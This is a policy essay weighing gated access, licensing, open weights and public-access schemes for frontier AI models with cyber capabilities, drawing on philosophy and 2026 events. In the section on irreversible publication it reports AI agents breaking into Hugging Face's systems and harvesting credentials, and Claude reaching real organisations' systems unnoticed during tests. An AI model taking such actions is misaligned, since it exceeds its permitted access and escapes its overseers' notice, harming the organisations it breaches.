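*Promote access* suits low-risk capabilities. The developer makes the model available to everyone, possibly including its weights, and offers defenders early access or discounts to encourage them to adopt it.

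*Manage access* suits the middle range. In the proponents' example, makers of operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers may use it to write code that proves a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the model with its ordinary safeguards.

*Deny by default* is for capabilities such as those that would give a small criminal group the power of a state. Only a few defenders get access, under continuous monitoring. The owner might even keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences for them.

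The developer chooses among defenders by how critical they are to others and how mature they are, meaning how securely they work and how readily they could adopt the tool. Two groups have first priority. "Keystone defenders", such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, are both critical and mature. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many operators of energy and water systems, are critical but short of staff and expertise. "Force multipliers", which include independent researchers and universities, are mature but less critical and come second. A small business that is neither mature nor critical would usually not qualify.

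Project Glasswing, which began with mostly keystone firms, provides evidence on whether such a head start works. Mosk compared publicly disclosed software flaws at 13 Glasswing firms with those at Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms with access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures and reported about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

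That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share exploited halves. The finding does address a different worry, that publishing many more flaws would help attackers. Mosk found no such effect, and he thinks this is because Mythos uncovered flaws attackers had not yet found.

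The study has further limits. Anthropic picked the firms, and the Chinese firms had their own AI tools and different disclosure rules, although Mosk checked for signs that China had tightened disclosure and found none. More important for the case for restricting access, no group of firms had Mythos while attackers had it too. Mosk's comparison therefore shows what access did for the firms that had it, but not how much worse they would have done had Anthropic released the model to everyone.

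### Unequal exposure to harm

Critics call certification unfair because it divides people into those with access and those without. Supporters reply that open access also creates a division, between victims who can use AI to defend themselves and those who cannot. *Sovereign by necessity? (2026)* describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money and run old systems. They face attackers strengthened by AI but cannot absorb AI defences. The paper extends the point to states.

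A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 and an attacker strikes only when he expects to gain more than that. A small clinic would pay a $20,000 ransom, but an attack on it succeeds one time in ten, so he expects to gain $2,000 and leaves it alone. He would take $10 million from a bank, and even though that attack succeeds only one time in a thousand, he expects to gain $10,000 and goes ahead.

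Now a capable model becomes available to everyone, and the cost of an attack falls to $1,000, which makes both the bank and the clinic worth attacking. The bank's security team uses the same model to find and fix its flaws, cutting the attacker's chances to one in twenty thousand. His expected return from attacking the bank is now $500, less than the attack would cost, so he leaves it alone. The clinic has no security team, so he attacks it instead.

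The figures are invented, but the sources support the mechanism. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense (2026)* argues that criminals rarely need perfect tools, only tools cheap enough to make more campaigns profitable, and that AI already has this effect on phishing and reconnaissance. For defenders, AI amplifies both strengths and weaknesses, because it works best for organisations that already know what equipment they have and log what happens on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to assure their quality, a concern that does not hold attackers back. It also cautions that the effect of AI on the frequency of attacks is still unknown, since a recorded increase may partly reflect better detection.

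The moral part of the argument is about which inequality matters more. A researcher who is refused access suffers a real loss, but he can apply again or use another model. The clinic and its patients did not choose to bear the risk and cannot opt out of it. If fairness gives special weight to people who neither consent to a risk nor profit from it, it favours the clinic over the researcher.

This conclusion depends on the certificate requirement keeping the capability from attackers. If they can get an equally good model elsewhere within months, the clinic gains only that time, which helps only if someone uses it to improve the clinic's defences.

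### What small defenders are offered

One objection is that vetting favours large organisations, which have compliance departments, long records and contacts at the AI companies. Advocates of gates acknowledge this danger. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggest subsidies to help smaller developers with the cost of compliance. Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They would keep Tier 2 broad and admit vetted researchers and auditors to Tier 3, which they think would limit this concentration but not eliminate it.

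Proponents of differential access have the fullest answer, which relies mostly on intermediaries. A water utility doesn't need to run a frontier model if the makers of its software use one to remove flaws before release. Security companies that monitor many small customers can use one on their behalf. The attack on the software company SolarWinds, whose tampered update went out to some 18,000 organisations, shows how much can depend on one supplier. Proponents also suggest discounts, technical help and public test sites for those who cannot adopt the tools alone, and they would admit large numbers of individual researchers after identity checks. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics? (2026)* makes a similar case for large-scale verified access, and contrasts OpenAI's programme, which has approved thousands of individuals, with a model restricted to a small group.

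Excluded researchers may even unintentionally help organisations that have no access. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code moved to software that Mythos had not searched. Mosk found that they reported 57% fewer flaws in the Glasswing firms' code, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

These benefits are plausible for flaws in widely used software, but many attacks on essential services do not depend on such flaws. The hackers who shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote-access account without multi-factor authentication and exploited no major software vulnerability. Poor configuration was also the main weakness in the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 and on Israeli water systems in 2020. Operators like these lose little if Anthropic refuses them Mythos and gain little if Microsoft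 is admitted. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* recommends that mid-sized firms use secure backups, strong authentication, prompt patching and shared security services, none of which requires a frontier model. Even when a supplier fixes a flaw, customers must install the patch, and Mosk's data do not show whether they did.

The selection rules cause a second difficulty. Differential access puts low-maturity critical organisations in the first priority group, but recommends advanced capabilities only for defenders that already meet basic standards of security and capacity to adopt. A struggling water utility could therefore have top priority and still not qualify. Having the model's owner do the testing would avoid this problem, but proponents admit that the price might be too high for those who need it most.

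Independent researchers can use the tools but are numerous and hard to oversee, so proponents expect them to be among the first to lose access when a model's capabilities rise sharply. Their access is therefore least secure when having the best model gives the greatest advantage.

The answer is weakest on who has a duty to small defenders. Toh and Jain would have public bodies administer the tiers, but differential access is mainly advice to developers, who choose which suppliers to admit and what discounts to offer. A hospital whose software supplier is left out has no claim against anyone. It also can't easily find out what it is missing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* observes that when only a few organisations can run a model, outsiders can hardly judge how accurate its findings are, how good the patches are, or which kinds of project benefit.

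## The case for access as the default

People who want access to be the default often cite cases such as a hospital that no AI company has admitted to its access programme. If the hospital could download a comparable model and run it itself, it would not need to apply. These advocates think anyone should be free to use, change or publish a model unless there is a strong reason to prevent it, and that the law should pursue people who use models to do harm. Some US states have written a similar presumption into right-to-compute laws. JP Schnapper-Casteras, general counsel of a venture capital firm, argues in the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* (2026) that regulators should focus on "conduct, not code".

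These people value independence as well as safety. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) explains that only a downloaded model can be its user's property, because a company that hosts a model sets the terms of use. The post is neutral on open weights, but it suggests that if AI becomes central to the economy, this difference could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". Anthropic's customers saw the difference in June, when they lost access to Fable 5 within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department.

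### What a licence can buy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), when OpenAI and others were proposing licences for the most powerful models.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with enforcement. A licence binds only developers who apply for one, and a criminal group or hostile state can train a model without applying. The regulator therefore has to find unlicensed training, and the usual proposal is to make data centres report customers who use unusually large amounts of computing power.

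Such reporting works only while a dangerous model needs that much computing power, and the cost of any given capability keeps falling as chips and algorithms improve. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same performance fell by a factor of 44. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $20 million in three years and $2.3 million in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor also estimated the cost of Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, which its makers trained on 384 chips for 60 days. At rental prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and they put the cost under $1 million because bulk customers pay less.

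To keep a given capability behind the licence, the regulator would have to keep lowering its threshold and monitor a growing number of customers and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that enforcement would take extraordinary government powers, and that even then a licence would gain "a few years of time" at most. After that, too many people could afford to train such a model for anyone to police them.

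Advocates of default access also argue that under licensing only a handful of companies could build the best models, which they consider dangerous. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer uses that model to assess applicants, someone it rates badly may be rejected for every job. The few companies building the models would also decide what chatbots may talk about, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who lack expertise.

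The inference from falling costs to futility is weak. The cost of a *fixed* capability falls, but the frontier also advances, and a regulator could stop requiring licences for older models as they became cheap. Licensing would then delay access to each new capability by some months or years, which is the kind of head start that differential access is meant to use. The enforcement problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raise also applies more to controls on compute and model release than to controls on users, since Anthropic can refuse a customer without surveillance of data centres.

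### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including licences and bans on open weights. They regard it as a single point of failure, because all the protection is lost at once if someone leaks the weights or an adversary learns to train an equivalent model.

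They prefer resilience, which means improving a society's capacity to absorb harm. They recommend early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, legal protection for safety researchers, and help for defenders in adopting AI. More cautiously, they also recommend competition and the release of open models. They concede that if AI became superintelligent, open models might make it harder to control, so governments should be ready to change course.

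By May 2026, when they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor thought nonproliferation could delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months, because publicly available models followed the frontier so closely. They compared the new models with older tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale that no human can match. Anyone could download them, and defenders gained more than attackers because they knew their own systems and paid for much of the tools' development. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such transitions can be painful, recalling that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

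Their essay also supplies a way to judge how drastic a government's intervention is. They consider whether it

- restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm;
- burdens people other than those who would cause the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of making law, for example by emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor ranked voluntary pre-release testing low on this scale and accepted that it could give defenders time to prepare. The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June, three weeks later, would rank much higher. Nobody had reported an attack using Fable 5, and the directive affected Anthropic and its foreign customers. It rested on existing export law, but the department issued it as a letter with no public criterion.

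Supporters of default access can also point to the US government's retreat from restricting encryption. In the 1990s, US officials restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

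Resilience would require security testing that schools, hospitals and power companies cannot now carry out, and the government would have to pass laws, find money and coordinate agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this, which is why a ban that the executive can impose alone looks attractive. Their remedy therefore depends on a capacity they say is missing. They reply that a country that relies on restriction and neglects its defences will suffer more when the restriction fails. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep models from bad actors may use up money and political attention that could have gone to patching and better infrastructure. That is possible, but Project Glasswing combined restriction with repair.

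### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the argument gained powerful supporters. Washington was discussing a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in what Fortune describes as his first post on X. The letter's full text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

Its signatories make four claims for open weights. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task. Competition among suppliers lowers costs and spreads the gains. Customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider. Outsiders can examine an open model and find and fix its weaknesses, whereas a few closed models are "a small number of single points of failure". The signatories ask the government to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers,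 invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, and want narrower laws against unlawful extraction.

By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, according to Microsoft, including Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI signed after the first version appeared. Two days before the letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had sent their own, which Schnapper-Casteras quotes. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey in Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products, and the coalition called a ban "a tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors would not face.

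Many of these firms would profit from the policy they recommend. The Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small developers, and that Meta's free models undercut rivals without hurting its advertising business. OpenAI had itself accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. These firms could still be right, and Anthropic, which refused to sign, has interests at stake too. The newspaper observes that Anthropic's preferred remedies, such as chip controls and compulsory safety tests, favour companies that already own the computing power.

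The letter commits its signatories to less than its size suggests. They oppose a ban on publishing weights, but they do not promise to publish any, and they do not discuss vetting the users of a hosted model. OpenAI could sign it and keep Daybreak. Anthropic's published response partly agrees with the letter. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the company said it had never advocated a ban, while warning of cyberattacks and biological attacks. It supports open models without dangerous capabilities. According to Astral Codex Ten, however, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Anthropic did not explain what should happen then.

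### Finding out what a technology is good for

The letter's signatories speak of taking AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and in doing so rely on a view of innovation that Narayanan and Kapoor state more fully. People discover the uses of a general-purpose technology by trying it at work and then reorganising the work around it, as manufacturers had to do with electricity. Rules written early can fix categories before anyone knows which ones matter. For example, a regulator might label all insurance work "high-risk", although one insurer uses AI to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms.

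A user gate that asks for a purpose in advance makes it harder to apply with an unusual use. Anthropic's tiers follow existing jobs in security, so someone whose use fits none of them has no obvious category to choose. Identity checks and delays also deter small experiments. A nurse with a free hour may try a model on the ward's rota, but she won't send in an identity document and wait several days to learn whether it helps. Each abandoned experiment is a small loss that nobody records, so the regulator sees the harm it prevents more easily than the uses it discourages.

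This is a good argument against a broad gate but a much weaker one against a narrow gate. The nurse can already use an ordinary model, and no security programme prevents her. She is affected only if the safeguards also catch harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did with some programming work. Narayanan and Kapoor also think some rules help. They credit an American law of 2000 on electronic signatures with building trust in online commerce, and the 2016 drone rules with a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots.

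### Who can afford a certificate

Suppose a licence costs a developer $5 million a year for testing, documentation, auditors and security. The cost hardly depends on the developer's size, because a model needs much the same tests whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. It therefore takes a much larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's.

| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost if duties start at $500 million |
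|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

A firm that would otherwise keep 20% of its revenue as profit needs $25 million in revenue to cover the $5 million licence. Firms with less revenue must find investors willing to pay for it, leave the market or sell themselves to a company that already has one. The $10 billion firm may gain, because it can win sales from the firms that left. At the same margin, it needs only $25 million of extra sales, or 0.25% of its revenue, to recover the price of its licence. An incumbent can therefore favour a costly rule out of self-interest, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor saw regulatory capture in the lobbying for licences.

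Several bills apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As the last column shows, this removes most of the problem by cutting the heaviest burden from 50% of revenue to 1%. It also gives the small firm a slight advantage over the large one. A firm just below that threshold has some reason to stay there, since it would need about $25 million in additional sales to recover the cost of crossing it, but this is a minor distortion for a company of that size.

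The exemption has drawbacks. Revenue does not measure danger, so a small laboratory with generous investors could be exempt and still release a model as capable as any on the market. Small firms can also lose indirectly, if a large developer that must comply stops publishing the weights on which they build. And a later government could lower the threshold. The newsletter post *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill whose full licensing scheme applies only above very large thresholds of revenue and AI spending. An early critic conceded that the bill would not kill open models, but still called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. The post replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever officials decide.

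The 50% figure is a limited guide to the burden on frontier developers. Few firms with $10 million in revenue train frontier models, and those that do rely on investors' money, so $5 million is a modest addition to a training budget of $100 million. The effect is strongest when the duties extend to firms that adapt or resell someone else's model. Delay may hurt a young developer more than the cost of testing. A three-month review takes a quarter of the time left to a company with a year's cash, while a large company can keep selling its older products.

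### Spectrum licences

The US Federal Communications Commission oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Tom Wheeler, who chaired it from 2013 to 2017, recalls in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that broadcast licences were meant to prevent interference between stations and to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry pressed successive regulators to weaken or drop these public duties, but broadcasters kept their exclusive right to broadcast. The licences gave their holders economic power, which they turned into political power and used to protect the licences.

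Wheeler also knows how people evade such a system. His commission closed a pirate station that consisted of an ordinary laptop and a cheap transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to grow out of open models in the same way.

The comparison is imperfect because two stations cannot share a frequency in the same place, so the commission had to exclude some applicants, however good they were. A regulator of AI could license every developer that passed its tests, which would make quasi-monopolies less likely. The political part of Wheeler's account applies better to AI, since licensed AI companies would also have money, expertise and regular contact with their regulator.

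Wheeler still wants regulation, with a new agency setting standards for the effects of AI that bind every provider, large or small. His model is another of the commission's jobs, checking that devices that emit radio signals do not interfere with others. A talking Elmo doll, for example, had to meet its criteria. Those criteria are compulsory too, but any number of toymakers can meet them, and none gains a right to keep others out.

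### Publication cannot be undone

Supporters of access restrictions object that nobody can recall a published model. The letter's signatories accept this premise and add that modified copies are hard to trace.

The events of July made the danger less hypothetical. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, published a *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describing how an autonomous system of AI agents entered the company's systems through a malicious dataset. Over a weekend, the agents collected credentials and moved between internal systems, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Fortune, OpenAI later said that its own models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* (2026) reports that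 this access went unnoticed for months.

Advocates of access answer that these were closed models held by their makers, so vetting the public would have prevented none of it. They also note that when Hugging Face's staff gave the attack records to commercial models for analysis, the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

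The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, saying that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack. A certificate obtained in advance might have served the same purpose. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme soon afterwards. Anthropic's Defense Access has covered the investigation of incidents since October. These programmes would still come too late for an organisation that first learned of them during an attack.

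The origin of the July attack also doesn't settle much about whether to publish model weights. OpenAI could restrict its models once it knew what they had done. If the weights had been public, anyone could have repeated the attack on purpose, and no company could have stopped it.

Nageswaran, in *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world* (2026), makes the usual arguments against a ban on open-weight models: that no law can reach copies already on thousands of computers, and that a ban would take the models away from the students, researchers and start-ups who find flaws and build protections, while wrongdoers kept their copies. His first point is true of models already published but is no reason to publish the next one. But a national ban on publication would do little if laboratories abroad soon released equivalent models, and by mid-2026 China was producing the best open ones.

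He therefore prefers better defence to a ban for cyberattacks. He makes an exception for biology, because defenders can block a computer virus and patch against it but cannot recall a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather guard the later steps of an attack, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, and stress that a bioterrorist also needs equipment and practical skill. Nageswaran thinks this need for skill was the real protection, and that a capable model removes much of it by helping a novice through the steps that fail. If he is right, screening would have to stop people whom lack of skill used to stop, and be in place before anyone published such a model.

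## The case for gates under public rules with guaranteed access

A critic can agree with Nageswaran that nobody should publish a model able to coach a novice through making a pathogen, and still object to the gates of 2026. Such a critic accepts gates for some capabilities but wants a public body to run them under published rules, and wants the people outside them to get a guaranteed share of the benefits. Political philosophers have made several arguments for these demands, which do not all support the same gate.

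### Rawls on justified inequality

In an essay of 1958 the American philosopher John Rawls called inequalities arbitrary unless one can reasonably expect them to work out for everyone's advantage, and unless the positions to which they attach are open to all. He had in mind any shared practice, and he counted the people "affected by it" along with those taking part. The patients of a clinic that has never used a frontier model therefore have a claim. A "person", Rawls added, may also be a nation or a business firm, so one can ask the same question on behalf of excluded companies and countries. (In later work he declined to extend his principle about economic inequality to relations between countries.)

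By the time of *Justice As Fairness*, his later statement of the theory, the wording had changed. Inequalities must attach to positions open to all under "fair equality of opportunity", and they must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. The second requirement is known as the difference principle. The change matters for a gate, as some invented scores for how well three groups fare can show:

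| Arrangement | Vetted firms | Independent researchers | Small clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Gate alone | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Gate with guaranteed access | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The gate alone fails the 1958 test, because the researchers drop from 8 to 5. Under the difference principle, it is better than open access because the clinics, who do worst, rise from 3 to 4, even though the gap between top and bottom grows. But the principle also requires the best available arrangement for whoever does worst, so the gate alone fails once a gate with guaranteed access becomes possible. A gate with guaranteed access passes both tests. In Rawls's terms, the position therefore rests on the factual claim that such an arrangement is achievable.

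Rawls meant his mature principles for a society's main institutions, and by "least advantaged" he meant people with poor life prospects overall. A security consultant who cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access is not one of them, so the difference principle gives his claim little support, though it gives considerable support to the claims of the clinic's patients.

His better argument is about opportunity. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, contrasts fair equality of opportunity with "careers open to talents", under which anyone able and willing may compete. Fair equality also requires that people of similar ability and ambition have similar chances, whatever class they were born into. Red Team Access fails even the weaker standard because it refuses individuals regardless of their record. A rule that admitted anyone with an expensive professional certificate would meet only the weaker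 standard, unless somebody helped poorer applicants get the certificate. Rawls ranked fair opportunity above the difference principle, so a gatekeeper could not excuse unfair admissions by citing the gate's benefits to clinics.

Both versions of the theory put equal liberty first, so if using a model is itself a liberty, no economic benefit to others can justify taking it away. The 1958 essay supports advocates of default access because it includes a right to "the most extensive liberty". The later text protects "basic rights and liberties", so they would have to show that running a model is a basic liberty like freedom of speech.

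### Equal standing and relative advantage

Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) attacked a view she called luck egalitarianism. Arneson (1999), in his reply to her, summarizes the view as holding that justice would remove every inequality in people's prospects that does not come from their own choices or faults. A luck egalitarian would object to any gate that depends on nationality, since nobody chooses where to be born.

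Anderson thought this missed the political purpose of equality, which is to end relationships in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others. She wanted a society whose members treat one another as equals and justify their conduct on terms the others can accept. According to The New Yorker's *The philosopher redefining equality* (2019), she thinks such a society requires that people have food, shelter and medical care, and what they need to take part in production, such as education.

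On Anderson's theory, the injustice lies in depending on someone else's unexplained will, not in unequal access itself. A pharmacist may handle drugs that her customers may not, and nobody is dominated if she must follow known rules. A firm whose business relies on Anthropic's model comes close to such dependence, because Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion. The June directive was worse in this respect, since its terms would have let Anthropic's American staff keep a model that their foreign colleagues had to give up, with no published reason.

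The theory also implies a minimum level of access. If people come to need a capable model to find work or contest an eviction, those without one can't take part in society as equals. A gate on using models to write software exploits leaves nearly everyone with that minimum, but a gate on general-purpose models might not.

Neither theory fully explains the complaint of a firm whose AI is adequate but worse than its rival's. The complaint depends on access being partly a positional good, meaning that its value to one holder depends on how much of it others have. A private tutor, for example, helps a pupil less in a competitive exam if every other candidate has one too. Leicht argues in *Cut Off*, an essay on the coming scarcity of frontier AI, that competition between firms, and between attackers and defenders, means people need the best AI and not merely "good enough AI".

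If relative position matters, a gate can harm the people it excludes even if their own tools stay the same. The harm is smaller where nobody is competing, for example when a scientist uses a restricted model to study a disease and publishes the results. But this is one harm to weigh against others. If relative position were all that mattered, denying everyone the best model would solve the problem, but then nobody could use it to fix software either.

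### The objection to secret discretion

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but objects to one person exercising that power in secret. In its examples, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, refuse the Democratic National Committee, and tell nobody. It could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It could also demand, as an undisclosed condition of release, that a model's answers follow a political line.

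The Center does not claim that any of this has happened, only that outsiders could not find out if it had. It would accept a temporary power to restrict models if Congress required disclosure, gave companies access to the courts, and perhaps kept the right to override the president.

Twenty-eight organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework his administration had finished in August. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they concede that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts, but insist that it has a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

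They also worried that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (hightechir) points out that with a classified benchmark, only developers who deal with the government can learn whether their models are covered. A small laboratory without an invitation may therefore not know which of its plans will trigger a review.

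Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI regulation with banking, where outside auditors need to know how the regulator defines a violation and savers need to know that their bank must meet strong standards. The comparison helps because savers can read the banking rules even though much of bank supervision, including the examiner's report on their own bank, is confidential.

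The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. By then a nonprofit, Protect Democracy, had sued to enforce its request for the framework and for the legal authority behind it. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's critique, notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters to Britain's AI Security Institute.

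Courts may not help the companies much. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that judges would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. But a company that has agreed to a voluntary review, even reluctantly, has no refusal or order to challenge in court.

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September has public terms, but it does not meet the demand either. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside auditors and a board committee, with no formal enforcement. Each company agreed to hire its own auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The reported terms do not cover who may use the models.

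### A public charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed in October that companies should need a public charter to work in AI at all. Her National AI Charter Act is an outline and not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval, and smaller ones the approval of a new National AI Charter Authority, which charter fees would fund.
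- Every charter would need reapproval after 10 years.
- Boards would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- High-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release.
- Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* adds that the government could revoke the charter of a company that behaved especially badly, forcing it to close.

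The outline combines a licence for the company with a release gate for some of its models. It addresses the complaint about secrecy better than anything the administration has done, since Congress debates in public. But it does not define "AI company". If the term covers every firm that builds a product on someone else's model, the rules could apply to many small businesses that pose none of the dangers that gates are meant to address. The $1 billion threshold is also a problem, because valuations depend on investor sentiment. A start-up could need an act of Congress after a good funding round without having changed its model.

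The charter would also do more to share money than to share access. Civil penalties and a tax on certain uses of data would fund "AI Bonds", which are payments to Americans. These payments might satisfy the difference principle, but a clinic would still have no right to use any model.

### A public token allowance

*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) starts from the people who use AI least. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, gives the example of Maria, who owns a taqueria in Texas. Her landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft an eviction notice and her insurer has used it to deny her claim, while her free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges.

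Frazier wants Congress to give every American a monthly allowance of tokens. The Treasury would buy them in bulk from certified providers, and Maria could spend hers on any of their models. The money would come from a levy on the revenue of large frontier developers or from the fund that already subsidises broadband. He prefers this to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's "Universal Basic Compute", which would give each citizen a share of a single company's model, and to Mark Zuckerberg's idea of an auction, which would not guarantee anyone access.

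An allowance of $10 a month for 340 million people would cost about $41 billion a year before any bulk discount. At the price of Mythos Preview, Maria could send the model 200,000 tokens and receive 40,000 back each month, enough for some serious legal questions but not for an AI agent that works all day. A model at a fifth of the price would give her five times as much. Paying for the allowance from the broadband fund would take money from people whose poor connections are part of the problem Frazier describes.

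His evidence that this would help is suggestive. He cites findings that law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time, and that people in removal proceedings are 35 percentage points less likely to be removed if they have a lawyer. But a lawyer also files the papers and appears at the hearing, and a tenant with good advice must still do both.

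The allowance removes the price barrier that kept small banks from using Mythos, but it does not address vetting. Maria's tokens would not unlock security work that a model's safeguards reserve for approved users. Somebody would also have to certify the providers, which would create another gate for sellers.

### Computing power in return for access

Leicht expects countries outside the United States to have the most trouble getting access. Serving each new customer takes scarce chips, so frontier developers do not need every market, and the US government can hold back access as leverage in unrelated disputes. He proposes that allies offer American companies cheap energy and favourable terms for data centres in return for contractually guaranteed access to frontier models.

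Breaking the guarantee would have consequences that breaking a plain promise of access would not. If the company broke it, the host country could cut off the power and leave the company with an expensive, useless building. If Washington ordered the company to break it, the companies facing those losses would lobby against the order.

The arrangement would probably work well against a company that wanted to sell its tokens elsewhere. It is weaker against a sudden order like that of 12 June, which Anthropic had to obey within hours, leaving little time for lobbying. If the host cut the power in response, it would also lose access to whatever the centre was running. A country also needs spare energy, money and secure buildings to make the offer. Leicht himself warns that weights are easier to steal from badly protected data centres, and that such thefts would make Washington less willing to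 allow these deals. Poorer countries would be left out, so the arrangement could help protect middle-sized allies but would not guarantee access for every country.

### Help with the cost of a certificate

Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for small developers in 2023, and bills in Congress contain milder help. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a transparency bill that would give small and new businesses a compliance plan, a three-month grace period and meetings with a technically competent official. FedScoop also reports that a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give a statutory basis to the National AI Research Resource, which provides data, training and other resources for AI development.

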